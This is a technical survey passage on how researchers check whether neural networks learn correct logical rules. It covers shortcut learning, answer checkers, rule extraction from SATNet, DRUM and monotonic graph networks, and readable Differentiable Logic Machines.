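The network had learned, among other things, to use the number of rules to predict the answer. An extra rule can make more statements provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often "yes" when a puzzle has many rules. Among the "rules first" puzzles, it was "yes" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. To test whether the network used this pattern, Zhang and colleagues selected puzzles so that the answer was "yes" half the time for every number of rules up to 80. On these puzzles, the original network's accuracy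 at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A network trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1% at depth 6 on the "labels first" test, compared with 57.3% for the original.

Removing one pattern helped but didn't solve the problem, and removing several at once quickly becomes impractical. The answer was "yes" for 90.8% of puzzles with 15 facts, and for 99.1% of those that also had 58 rules of a certain average length. Only 0.9% of this last group have the answer "no", so a balanced set can keep just 1.8% of the group, and the researchers would have to generate about 56 times as many puzzles. Other combinations could be worse, and nobody can list all the patterns in advance.

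Unlike the blocks-world network, BERT made some mistakes even on puzzles like those in its training, so 100,000 samples would have exposed them. The number of rules is also harder for an NLM to use, because taking a maximum shows whether something exists but not how often it occurs. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust scores from a single generator, but it isn't evidence that NLMs make the same mistake.

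A network can also score almost perfectly on random tests and still fail on other kinds of input. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer Transformers to decide which nodes of a graph are connected by a path. Each training graph had 20 nodes, and each possible edge was present with a probability of 8%. On new graphs of this kind, the trained networks almost always classified every pair of nodes correctly. They almost never did so on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate groups of ten nodes in which each node is linked to all the others in its group.

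Random testing would almost never reveal this failure, because by a standard count only about one in 300 million random graphs with these settings consists of two ten-node chains. Ye and colleagues found it because they knew the correct rule and chose graphs on which a cruder rule would fail.

In their analysis, the cruder rule depends on how many edges each node has. Two nodes with many edges are usually connected in a random graph, but the rule fails if they belong to separate groups. In a simplified type of Transformer with L layers and no negative weights, the proper method can follow paths of at most 3^L edges, or 9 for two layers. It can't give the right answer on graphs with longer paths, so training on them favours guessing from the number of edges. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs from the training data, an ordinary two-layer Transformer learned a method that also worked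 on the chains. Including a few graphs with longer paths did little harm. But when all the paths were well below the limit, the network didn't learn to handle longer ones.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also found that a Transformer can generalise if it has suitable training data. After training on chains that took at most four steps to follow, the network could handle chains that took up to eleven.

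Dong and colleagues' graph tasks covered only paths of up to four or six edges, and their networks had enough layers to follow both. If NLMs behave like these Transformers, keeping the paths short enough for the networks to follow may have helped them learn the right rule. A user who trained an NLM on paths longer than it could follow would have more reason to suspect that it had learned a shortcut.

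Some learned rules are absurd. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) studies networks that predict missing facts in large databases. One trained network's predictions followed the rule that if a sport is part of an Olympic Games, then that sport is the region that governs those Games. A test would reveal this only if it included questions about which region governs an Olympic Games.

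### Right answers from misread pictures

A system can get one question wrong and still correctly answer another that depends on it. This often happens when a network identifies what is in a picture and a rule then draws a conclusion from it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system gives accurate answers that fit the rule but misidentifies what is in the picture.

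For example, suppose a driving system has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and training tells it only whether the car should have stopped. The system can mistake pedestrians for red lights without giving a wrong answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes an autonomous ambulance that reuses the same image network with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could then mistake a pedestrian in front of it for a red light and drive on.

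The number of possible shortcuts can be very large. Suppose a network reads two pictures of digits, one at a time, and a fixed rule then determines whether their sum is even or odd. The answer is always right if the network reads every even digit as some even digit and every odd digit as some odd digit. It is also always right if the network reads every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even, because the two errors cancel. Each case allows 5^10 ways of reading the ten digits, for a total of 19,531,250, and only one of them is correct. Testing the final answers cannot distinguish between them, even if the tests include every pair of digits.

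If the answer is the sum itself, there are no shortcuts. Two 3s have to add up to 6, so the network can only classify a 3 as a 3, and the same is true of every other digit.

In these examples, people supply the rule. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied networks that must also learn the rule, which allows many more shortcuts. They separately scored, from 0 to 1, the final answers, the digits the network identified, and the rule when given the correct digits. On the even-or-odd task, one system scored 0.99 for answers, 0.07 for digits and 0.50 for the rule, which is about chance. On the sum task, another system scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00.

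They also trained a network on a biased version of the even-or-odd task that left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The network scored 0.99 on new pairs of the kinds it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. A simple wrong rule would explain this, in which the network reads each digit as 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracts the second from the first. This rule correctly gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two of the same kind, but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, which is wrong.

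Giving the network the correct digits during training raised its score on the missing pairs from 0.01 to only 0.40. Examples that taught it the rule but not the digits left the score at 0.01. Using both raised the score to 0.97, but the score for the rule on those pairs was still only 0.69.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) traces the problem to training on the final answer, which is only a stand-in for what the network should have identified. More examples of the same kind therefore don't help. Checking whether the task allows shortcuts is more useful, and it doesn't require examining any network. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide formal procedures for this check in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines when a set of constraints allows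 shortcuts and how much computation it takes to find out.

If a task allows no shortcuts, a high score is much stronger evidence that the network has learned the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and the network, perfect performance on such a task implies that the network has learned the right concepts and the right rule. However, the network has to match the whole distribution of data perfectly, and a finite test can only suggest that it does. The proof is also limited to systems that turn pictures into concepts and concepts into answers, so it doesn't apply directly to an NLM. But any training set may allow shortcuts, including the family data, where "has a father" and "has a mother" may be impossible to tell apart.

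### Checking each answer instead of the network

Sometimes a user doesn't need to know whether the network is always right, because each answer is easy to check. The Recurrent Transformer failed on about 90 of the 18,000 Sudoku puzzles in its harder test. A short program can catch every failure by checking that the grid keeps the clues and that every row, column and box contains all nine digits.

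If the check fails, the program can pass the puzzle to a conventional solver. The system then never gives a wrong answer if the checker and the solver are correct. People can read both of these programs or prove them correct. A bad network only makes the system slower. Conventional solvers are already fast on ordinary Sudoku, but this arrangement could save time on puzzles that require a long search.

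A checker also makes it worthwhile for the system to retry a puzzle. Ren and Liu took a majority vote among attempts at relabelled puzzles, but a system with a checker can accept any attempt that passes, even if all the others are wrong.

However, the combined system's success isn't evidence about the network's rule. As the comparison with Hathidara and Pandey's network showed, random guesses can also succeed if a checker rejects the wrong ones.

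Several of Dong and colleagues' tasks are easy to check in this way. To check that an array of 50 numbers is sorted, a program compares 49 pairs of neighbours. Since the agent can only swap numbers, it can't have lost any. For the blocks world, the program compares the final arrangement with the target. The simulator ignores invalid moves, so a bad agent only wastes time. A robot moving real blocks could do damage along the way, so it would be safer to run the whole plan in a simulator first.

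The program checks that a path starts and ends at the right nodes and that each step follows an edge. These checks don't show that the path is the shortest. The program could show that by computing every node's distance from the start, but this is already a way of finding the shortest path, so the network would no longer be needed. A claim that no path exists is also harder to check, because there is no path to inspect. The network would have to supply a group of nodes that contains the start but not the target and has no edge leading out of it.

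In visual Sudoku, the program can confirm that the finished grid is valid, but not that its digits match the handwritten clues. If the network misreads a 1 as a 7 and finds a valid grid with the 7, the answer passes the check but is still wrong.

Checking an NLM's answers doesn't help with family relations. When an NLM computes whether x is the maternal great-uncle of y, it outputs a single number. To check whether the answer is right, a program has to determine whether y's mother has a parent whose own mother or father also has x as a son. That program contains the full definition of a maternal great-uncle, so it could replace the network.

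The Sudoku checker also contains the rules of Sudoku, but filling in a grid takes more than knowing the rules. The network does the hard part, searching for a solution, and the checker only has to recognise one. Identifying great-uncles requires no such search, because applying the definition to a pair of people takes only a few look-ups.

If nobody can write down the definition, the only complete check is to ask someone who knows the right answer, which is usually impractical to do every time. A partial check can still catch some errors. For example, a great-uncle has to be male, so a program can reject any answer that names a woman. But a network that confused maternal great-uncles with paternal ones would still pass that check, because both are male.

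## Can readable rules be extracted after training?

Researchers have extracted explicit rules from several kinds of trained network, and in one case proved the rules correct. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) used SATNet, the network layer that did so badly on the harder 9×9 Sudoku puzzles. They trained it on 4×4 Sudoku, extracted a formula, and proved that the formula gives the right answer to every puzzle with a single solution. But their method depends on SATNet's unusual design, and the proof required comparing the formula with the true rules of Sudoku.

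### How SATNet represents a clause

SATNet solves a version of MaxSAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. In 4×4 Sudoku, each of the 16 cells has four variables, one for each possible digit, for a total of 64. A table called S has a row for each clause and a column for each variable. In the original design, an entry is 1 if the clause contains the variable, −1 if it contains the variable with a "not", and 0 otherwise. An extra column, for "true", has −1 in every row.

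Gradient descent can't work with values that jump between true and false, so SATNet replaces each variable with a vector of length 1. A fixed vector, T, means "true", and its opposite, −T, means "false". The clues fix some of the vectors. SATNet then chooses the others to make this cost as small as possible:

```
cost = sum over all rows of | −T + s1·v1 + s2·v2 + … |²
```

The bars stand for the length of a vector. For the clause "a or b", the row gives −T + a + b. If at least one variable is true, this sum is T or −T, with a squared length of 1. If both are false, it is −3T, with a squared length of 9. Breaking the clause therefore adds 8 to the value being minimized.

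A vector can also point in some other direction, and SATNet converts its angle from T into a probability of "true", which is 0.67 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees. Training compares these probabilities with the solution and adjusts the entries of S, which can take any value. The designer chooses the number of rows in S and can add auxiliary variables, which are not part of the puzzle but can hold intermediate results.

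### Why the rows of S are not rules

If the trained rows were roughly clauses, rounding their entries to 1, −1 and 0 would recover the rules. Li and colleagues tried this on a network that solved 99.89% of its 4×4 test puzzles. They rounded S at every possible cut-off and gave the resulting clauses to an exact MaxSAT solver. None of the rounded versions solved any of the test puzzles.

One reason is that many tables S give the same network. Multiplying out the squares shows that the cost depends on S only through the table C = SᵀS, whose entries are the dot products of pairs of columns of S. Replacing two rows p and q with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 changes S but leaves C, and therefore every answer, the same. Nothing in training favors the one version whose rows look like clauses.

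Li and colleagues also tried the reverse by putting the true rules of 4×4 Sudoku into S, but the network solved only 53.95% of the test puzzles. So S is a poor place to store these rules even when they are correct.

The trouble comes from clauses with more than two parts. SATNet gives the clause "a or b or c" a penalty of 16 if all three variables are false, 4 if one is true, 0 if two are true and 4 if all are true. The last three cases satisfy the clause equally, but only one has no penalty. Likewise, the clause that a cell holds a 1, 2, 3 or 4 has a penalty of 9 if the cell holds one digit and only 1 if it holds two. The clauses against repeated digits have the opposite effect, but this distortion may help explain the low score.

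For the parity function, the distortion wipes out the rule completely. Parity makes c true when exactly one of a and b is true, which takes four clauses. The table compares the cost of a right answer and a wrong one when a and b are both true:

| Clause | Entries for "true", a, b, c | Cost if c is false (right) | Cost if c is true (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a, or not b, or not c | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 | 16 |
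| not a, or b, or c | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| a, or not b, or c | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| a, or b, or not c | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | 16 |

The wrong answer violates one clause, which raises the total, but the other three clauses lower it by the same amount. With the true rules, every off-diagonal entry of C is zero, so the total is 16 for any choice of vectors and SATNet has nothing to optimise.

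A trained SATNet nevertheless learns parity perfectly, because its entries aren't limited to 1, −1 and 0. For example, a single row can do the job with an auxiliary variable d:

```
| −T + a + b − c − 2d |²
```

If c is right, some value of d makes the cost 0, but if c is wrong, the cost is at least 4 whatever d is. This row isn't a clause, and rounding the −2 to −1 would stop it from distinguishing a right c from a wrong one when a and b are both true, because the lowest cost would then be 1 for either value of c.

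### Reading C as a list of equalities

Li and colleagues therefore decoded C instead of S. The cost is the sum, over all pairs of variables, of c(i,j) times the dot product of vectors i and j. When c(i,j) is positive, the cost is lower if the two variables differ, and when it is negative, the cost is lower if they are equal. Each entry of C can therefore be read as a statement "i equals j" with a weight of −2·c(i,j), and the aim is to maximize the total weight of the true statements. They call this form "maximum equality".

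Equalities can express ordinary clauses, as long as one of the variables stands for "true". The clause "a or b" becomes three statements:

```
weight −w:  a = b
weight  w:  a = true
weight  w:  b = true
```

The total is −w + w + w = w if both are true, w if only one is true, and −w if neither is. Longer clauses need auxiliary variables, but with enough of them this form can represent any rule in propositional logic, which uses "and", "or" and "not" but has no variables for objects.

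Standard solvers accept clauses rather than equalities, so the last step adds a variable d for each pair:

```
if w > 0:   must hold:  (not a, or b, or not d)   (a, or not b, or not d)
            weight w:   d
if w < 0:   must hold:  (not a, or not b, or d)   (a, or b, or d)
            weight −w:  not d
```

The result is a weighted MaxSAT formula, in which some clauses must hold and the others earn their weight when they are true.

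Li and colleagues print parts of a decoded formula for 4×4 Sudoku next to the rules that people would write. The human version has 64 variables and 320 clauses, and each clause makes sense by itself. For example, one says that the first and last cells of the bottom row can't both hold a 2. The decoded version has 1,057 variables and 2,977 clauses. One of its statements adds its weight to the total when "the first cell holds a 1" and "the first cell holds a 2" have different values. This isn't a rule of Sudoku, because both are false in any grid that starts with a 3. Only the total over all the statements separates valid grids from invalid ones. The formula is explicit enough for a solver to use, but a person reading it line by line would not recognise it as Sudoku.

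### The proof of equivalence

An exact solver using the decoded formula solved every 4×4 test puzzle. SATNet had failed on about nine of roughly 8,560, so those mistakes came from its approximate solving method, not from the rules it had learned.

To prove this for all puzzles, Li and colleagues first had to define what it means for a weighted formula to match ordinary rules. They give three conditions:

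| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unique functional equivalence | Whenever the true rules allow exactly one solution, the highest-scoring assignment is unique and is that solution |
| General functional equivalence | Whenever the true rules allow any solution, every highest-scoring assignment is one of the allowed solutions |
| Threshold condition | Some score separates all assignments that obey the true rules from all those that break them |

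They proved unique functional equivalence for 4×4 Sudoku by checking all 85,632 minimal puzzles, in which every clue is needed to make the solution unique. The proof also covers puzzles with more clues, because any puzzle with one solution contains a minimal puzzle with the same solution. Adding clues only rules out other candidates, so if the solution had the highest score in the minimal puzzle, it still has the highest score in the larger one.

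The threshold condition implies general functional equivalence, and a solver can test it without checking each puzzle. The learned formula passed only when Li and colleagues combined it with the hand-written rule that a cell can't hold two digits, so the stronger proof applies to a formula that people partly wrote.

Results were better on tasks involving strings of symbols. SATNet learned parity for strings of 20 and 40 bits, binary addition of up to 30 bits, and counting occurrences of a symbol modulo 2, 4, 8 or 16. For all of these tasks, checking the allowed inputs established general functional equivalence.

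Li and colleagues could not prove that the formula they decoded from SATNet matches the rules of 9×9 Sudoku. SATNet solved 88.30% of the test puzzles, compared with the 98.3% its designers reported on the same data, probably because Li and colleagues no longer forced each cell to hold exactly one digit. The decoded formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and neither of two solvers could verify it or find a counterexample within hours. Li and colleagues could only check the failed puzzles, where the right solution always scored higher than SATNet's wrong answer. This check covers only one wrong grid per puzzle, so another wrong grid could still score higher than the solution. The paper's abstract reports 100% accuracy and formal equivalence for Sudoku without saying that both apply only to the 4×4 version.

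Even for 4×4 puzzles, the proof needed the true rules, both to list the puzzles and to judge the answers. The method can therefore confirm that a network has rediscovered a known rule, but for an unknown rule there would be nothing to compare the extracted formula with. Testing the minimal puzzles doesn't require extraction, because anyone could run SATNet itself on all 85,632. Extraction helped more with the threshold condition, which a solver can test on a formula but not on a network that only returns answers.

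### Extraction or a new model?

Ordinary SATNet produces a table C with no zeros, so its formula needs three clauses for every pair of variables. For 9×9 Sudoku, that is about 800,000 clauses even without auxiliary variables. To get shorter formulas, Li and colleagues built a variant, SATNet*, which learns C directly and sets its smallest entries to zero after each pass through the data. On 4×4 Sudoku, about 53% of the entries became zero and accuracy was 99.90%. On 9×9 Sudoku, the variant learned more slowly and the formula still had hundreds of thousands of clauses.

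SATNet* is a new model because it changes the training. But Li and colleagues also decoded ordinary SATNet after normal training, and its formula passed the same check on 4×4 puzzles. The main result therefore shows that a formula can be extracted from an ordinarily trained model, and the sparse training only makes that formula smaller.

A better reason to hesitate over the word is that the formula and the exact solver together solve puzzles that the network gets wrong, so they aren't a copy of the network. They find exact solutions to the problem that SATNet solves approximately. The proof applies to the formula, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the formula and the solver instead of SATNet.

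This is an improvement for someone who wants to solve puzzles. It is possible because SATNet's weights only set the terms of an optimisation problem. A Recurrent Transformer has no table of weights with that role. SATNet's rules also aren't lifted, because SATNet has separate variables for every cell and digit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle rules with variables for objects.

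### Sound, complete and faithful rules

Anyone who wants to understand or audit a network needs rules that reproduce its conclusions, including the wrong ones. Rules are sound for a network if, on every dataset, the network draws every conclusion that the rules give. They are complete if, on every dataset, they give every conclusion that the network draws. Rules that are both are called faithful. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022) criticises earlier work for claiming without justification that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a network.

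*NN2Rules* (2022) can convert some ordinary neural classifiers into lists of rules that always agree with the network. Shorter lists are easier to read but not exact. They agreed with the network 99.2% of the time on a dataset about income and 95.9% on one about contraception.

Rules about relations are harder. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, studied DRUM, a model that predicts missing facts in a database by following chains of relations. In one of their examples, the model counts how many flu patients Alice has been in contact with and predicts that she has flu if the count exceeds 1.5. The obvious rule to extract is:

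```
diagnose(x,y) ← contact(x,z), diagnose(z,y)
```

The usual method gives each rule a score and keeps those above a cut-off. This rule scores 1. If the cut-off is 1.5, the same as the model's threshold, the method discards the rule and can't explain any of the model's predictions, so the result is sound but incomplete. If the cut-off is below 1, the method keeps the rule. The result is then unsound, because the rule predicts flu after a single contact but the model doesn't.

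No cut-off can fix this, because the rule language has no way to count. The language is Datalog, whose rules look like the grandparent rule, and Wang and colleagues prove that some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program. A faithful rule for the example has to mention two different patients:

```
diagnose(x,y) ← contact(x,z), contact(x,w), z ≠ w, diagnose(z,y), diagnose(w,y)
```

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a faithful program of this extended kind for any DRUM model, but it is far too slow for general use. The algorithm goes through every combination of how often each chain of relations occurs. Ten relations, each usable in either direction, form 420 chains of one or two steps. Even with only two possible counts per chain, there would be 2^420, or about 10^126, combinations.

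The practical alternatives either explain few of the model's predictions or restrict what the model can compute. In tests on standard databases, the usual extracted rules accounted for less than 7% of DRUM's predictions. Wang and colleagues also simplified the model by replacing its sums with maximums, so that it checks whether a chain exists instead of counting chains. They could then extract a faithful program in under three minutes. The simplified model had about the same F1 score (a combined measure of missed facts and false ones) as DRUM on some databases. It scored higher than DRUM on a set of family relations (93.1% compared with 89.4%) but much lower on another database (31.9% compared with 85.4%).

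A faithful program can expose mistakes that an accuracy score hides. One of the top ten rules from the simplified model's family program is:

```
uncle(x,y) ← brother(x,z), uncle(z,y)
```

In words, the rule is that your uncle's brother is your uncle, but he could also be your father. The program is faithful to the network, so the mistake is in the network, not the extraction. A reader can spot it in seconds, but it might lower a test score only a little.

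### How monotonicity turns one test into a proof

If adding facts can never make a network withdraw a conclusion, a single run can prove that a rule is sound. In 2022, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, designed a graph neural network with this property. A graph neural network gives each object a vector and updates it with information from the object's neighbours. In their version, each layer computes:

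```
v ← σ( A·v + B·max(vectors of the neighbours) + b )
```

Each type of link has its own table B. All the weights in A and B are zero or positive, though the constants in b can be negative, and σ is a function that never decreases.

To test a rule, the researcher replaces each variable with a different made-up name, gives the network only the facts in the rule's body, and checks whether it outputs the rule's head. For example, to test the rule that x is a sibling of y whenever y is a sibling of x, the researcher enters only the fact sibling(b,a). If the network outputs sibling(a,b), the rule is sound on every dataset.

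Any real case of the rule can differ from this small test in two ways. The dataset may contain more facts, which can only raise values because the weights aren't negative. Two of the rule's variables may also refer to the same object. Merging two objects can leave an object with fewer neighbours, which could lower a sum over them and might remove the conclusion, but it doesn't change the maximum. With the maximum, neither difference can remove the conclusion, so one test is enough to tell whether the rule holds.

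Tena Cucala and colleagues also prove that a faithful Datalog program exists for every such network, and that only finitely many rules need checking. However, the rules may be very long. For a network with two layers and vectors of ten numbers, the theorem allows rules about one object with up to 1,861 variables. In practice they extracted only the rules with one or two atoms in the body. These short rules were sound and reproduced most of the network's predictions on the benchmarks, though the share of true facts found fell by 1.6% on average. One network still had 82,003 rules with two atoms, which would take nine and a half days to read at ten seconds each.

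The guarantee limits which rules the network can learn. This network can conclude that two objects are related only if some fact in the data already mentions both of them. It therefore can't learn that a parent's parent is a grandparent unless the data also link the grandparent and the grandchild directly. It also can't learn any rule that contains a "not".

Later work relaxes some of the restrictions. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) allows sums as well as maximums. Each of these networks is also exactly equivalent to a program in Datalog with inequalities, because once enough neighbours have pushed a sum over the threshold, more of them can't change the answer. A computer can work out the program from the weights, but the paper leaves practical methods to future work. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations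 for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends the soundness check to networks that predict links by giving each pair of objects a score.

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that average over neighbours. Restricting the weights to non-negative values slightly improved performance on test data built from monotonic rules but substantially reduced it on data that contradict such rules. One sound rule from a university database classifies anyone who advises somebody as an assistant professor. The rule is sound for the network but false of universities, because other professors advise students too.

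A network trained without restrictions may have no rules to extract. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* reports that ordinary networks had no sound Datalog rules, even when the data was generated with monotonic rules. These networks add up the values of a node's neighbours and can use negative weights, so enough additional neighbours can cancel a conclusion that a Datalog rule would still draw.

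### Approximate rules from a Transformer

For Transformers, the available method gives up exactness. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extract rules from any chosen layer of a network that sorts inputs into classes. The method has four steps:

1. For each class, find the units that best separate it from the others, and choose a cut-off for each. "This unit is above its cut-off" becomes a predicate.
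2. Record which of these predicates are true for each training example of the class. Each distinct pattern becomes a clause, and "or" joins the clauses.
3. Train a decision tree to shorten the rule.
4. Find out what each predicate responds to in the input, for instance by hiding a word and checking whether the predicate becomes false.

On four small benchmarks, NEUROLOGIC's rules agreed with the network 90.3% to 92.7% of the time. The true rule is known for one benchmark, where each example is ten numbers between 0 and 1 and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Two short clauses can express it, but NEUROLOGIC produced 10.8 clauses on average, and they matched the network 90.3% of the time.

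Geng and colleagues then applied the method to DistilBERT, a six-layer Transformer with 66 million weights, which another developer had trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. The rules from the last layer labelled 80.58% of the tweets correctly, and the network 80.59%. Two systems can be equally accurate and still give different labels. If the rules and the network made their mistakes on different tweets, they could disagree on as many as 39% of the tweets.

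The 114 clauses for the four emotions also describe only units in the last layer, by which point the network had done most of its processing. Rules from the first layer were right for only 38.92% of the tweets. To make the predicates readable, Geng and colleagues linked them to words and their positions. The main rule for sadness responded to words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Used alone, these word cues had an F1 score of 0.499 for sadness. That is better than the 0.297 of a standard emotion dictionary, but it shows that the readable version is only a rough approximation.

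### What this leaves for the two main networks

None of these experiments used a Neural Logic Machine or a Recurrent Transformer. In 2022, Tena Cucala and colleagues noted that Dong and colleagues had provided no algorithm for extracting rules from a trained Neural Logic Machine. In 2023, Li and colleagues wrote that verifying the rules learned by either network is infeasible because the rules are stored in its weights.

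A trained NLM with true-or-false inputs already has an exact formula, so "infeasible" is too strong as a general claim for NLMs. The problem is the formula's length. Monotonicity could also help. If an NLM had no negative weights and used only the maximum in Reduce, adding people or facts could never lower its outputs. A researcher could then run the network on three people and two facts, such as "x is the father of z" and "z is the mother of y". Four such runs, one for each combination of father and mother, could prove that the network never misses a grandparent in a family of any size. Proving that it never reports a false one would take a separate argument, because some other combination of facts might also trigger the output. Restricting the network this way would also rule out tasks such as the blocks world, where a block is moveable only if nothing is on top of it.

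Readable rules are harder to extract from the Recurrent Transformer. NEUROLOGIC could in principle treat each digit in each cell as a separate class, which would produce 729 sets of rules for a 9×9 grid. These rules would describe the vectors after the last repetition, when the network has already solved the puzzle, and they would only approximate its answers.

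## Can a network be built so that its weights are rules?

Rules are hard to extract from a Neural Logic Machine (NLM) because each unit can combine dozens of inputs with arbitrary weights. *Differentiable Logic Machines* describes a network, the DLM, that keeps the NLM's layers but restricts each unit to the "and" or the "or" of a few predicates (usually two) selected during training. If every unit ends up with a clear choice of predicates, the weights can be read as a logic program.

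This restriction did not reduce accuracy on family trees and graphs. On harder tasks, the network learned a readable program only when it was trained to copy a teacher. Similar designs for Transformers have produced incorrect programs that are thousands of lines long.

### How the weights harden into a program

Like an NLM, a DLM represents predicates as arrays and applies Expand, Reduce and Permute. It also gives its units the negation of each predicate (1 − p) and the constants "true" and "false". The constants let a predicate pass through a layer unchanged, because "p and true" is the same as p.

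A unit that combines two predicates has two slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of the available predicates P:

```
Q  = sum over P of w(P)·P,     where w(P)  = exp(θ(P)/τ) / sum over R of exp(θ(R)/τ)
Q′ = sum over P of w′(P)·P,    where w′ has its own set of θ values

"and" unit:  Q·Q′
"or" unit:   Q + Q′ − Q·Q′
```

Training adjusts the θ values. The weights in a slot are positive and sum to 1, and lowering the temperature τ concentrates them on the predicate with the largest θ. With 64 predicates to choose from, a unit needs 128 weights. Differentiable ILP, which weights combinations of predicates instead, would need 2,016 for the same choice of pairs.

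Suppose an "or" unit is learning "parent" and can choose between father(x,y), mother(x,y) and "false". The θ values are 2, 1 and 0 in one slot and 1, 2 and 0 in the other. The table shows what happens as the temperature falls:

| Temperature | Weights in the first slot (father, mother, false) | Output if x is a parent of y | Output if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.88 | 0 |
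| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.00000 | 0.99995 | 0 |

To print the program, a script keeps the predicate with the largest weight in each slot:

```
parent(x,y) ← father(x,y) or mother(x,y)
```

It works backwards from the output and leaves out every unit that the answer doesn't depend on.

However, a network can classify every example correctly even when the program read from its weights is wrong. If both slots give father a weight of 0.525 and mother a weight of 0.475, the network outputs 0.77 for fathers and 0.72 for mothers. Both outputs are above 0.5, so the network classifies every parent correctly. But father has the larger weight in both slots, so the program becomes "father or father" and misses every mother.

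To help training avoid such mixtures, *Differentiable Logic Machines* adds random noise to the θ values, which keeps a unit from settling too early on one predicate. The noise and the temperature decrease during training. The method also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. On the family and graph tasks, the temperature fell only from 1 to about 0.5, so the θ values also had to move far apart.

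The paper measured how much each device helped, using five runs per task and testing the hardened rules:

| Training method | Runs that gave perfect rules | Average accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 58% | 97.3% |
| Noise that stays constant | 68% | 97.7% |
| No dropout | 70% | 99.3% |
| Noise from a normal distribution | 80% | 99.7% |
| Full method (noise from a Gumbel distribution) | 95% | 99.8% |

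Without noise, 42% of the runs ended with a faulty rule, even though average accuracy was above 97%.

### Readable and unreadable networks on the same tasks

The final version of *Differentiable Logic Machines*, from 2023, compares DLMs with NLMs on Dong and colleagues' ten family and graph tasks. The best DLM for each task scored 100%, including on families of 100 people and graphs of 50 nodes. With ten runs per task, 95 of 100 DLM runs succeeded, compared with 86 of 100 NLM runs. Two tasks account for eight of the nine additional successes. Seven DLM runs and two NLM runs succeeded on maternal great-uncles, and nine DLM runs and six NLM runs succeeded on paths of up to six edges.

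This comparison may not be quite fair. The NLM counts match Dong and colleagues' on every task, and an earlier draft of *Differentiable Logic Machines* says the NLM results came from their paper. Dong and colleagues counted runs whose training error fell below a threshold, while a DLM run counted only if it made no mistakes on the test problems, so the same network could score differently by the two standards.

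Differentiable ILP solved nine of the ten tasks. Dong and colleagues also reported this result, but they did not say how many runs succeeded. Another readable system, described in *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, got perfect results on only four tasks, though its designers had not tuned it for them.

A DLM takes more time and memory to train than an NLM, but its extracted program is cheaper to run:

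| | NLM | DLM |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparents: training | 1,357 seconds, 70 MB | 1,629 seconds, 382 MB |
| Grandparents: testing with 100 people | 17 seconds, 6,093 MB | 10 seconds, 1,002 MB |
| Grandparents: testing with 130 people | Out of memory | 19 seconds, 2,161 MB |
| Exactly two outgoing edges: training | 2,522 seconds, 844 MB | 3,238 seconds, 1,372 MB |
| Exactly two outgoing edges: testing with 15 nodes | 9 seconds, 4,342 MB | 3 seconds, 254 MB |
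| Exactly two outgoing edges: testing with 20 nodes | Out of memory | 5 seconds, 732 MB |

The program saves memory because it computes only the predicates it needs and stores them as true or false.

### What readability costs an agent

The drawback appears in reinforcement learning. In three small blocks-world tasks with a fixed number of blocks, the readable DLM earned the same reward as the NLM and slightly more than an agent based on differentiable ILP. The table gives the average reward of the best run on Dong and colleagues' three harder tasks, where "None" means that training produced no working program.

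| Task | NLM | DLM, readability not required | Readable DLM | Readable DLM, taught in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 10 numbers | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Sorting, 50 numbers | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| Path finding, 10 nodes | 0.970 | 0.970 | None | 0.970 |
| Path finding, 50 nodes | 0.970 | 0.970 | None | 0.970 |
| Blocks world, 10 blocks | 0.888 | 0.904 | None | 0.894 |
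| Blocks world, 50 blocks | 0.153 | 0.159 | None | 0.230 |

So making the agent readable didn't hurt its performance on sorting, but ordinary training could not produce a readable agent for the other two tasks. *Differentiable Logic Machines* attributes this to a conflict between hardening the weights and the curriculum, which starts agents on small problems. If the weights harden during an early lesson, the agent gets a rule that works only for small problems and is hard to change. If they stay soft until the last lesson, the agent learns a mixture that works well but doesn't convert into a good program.

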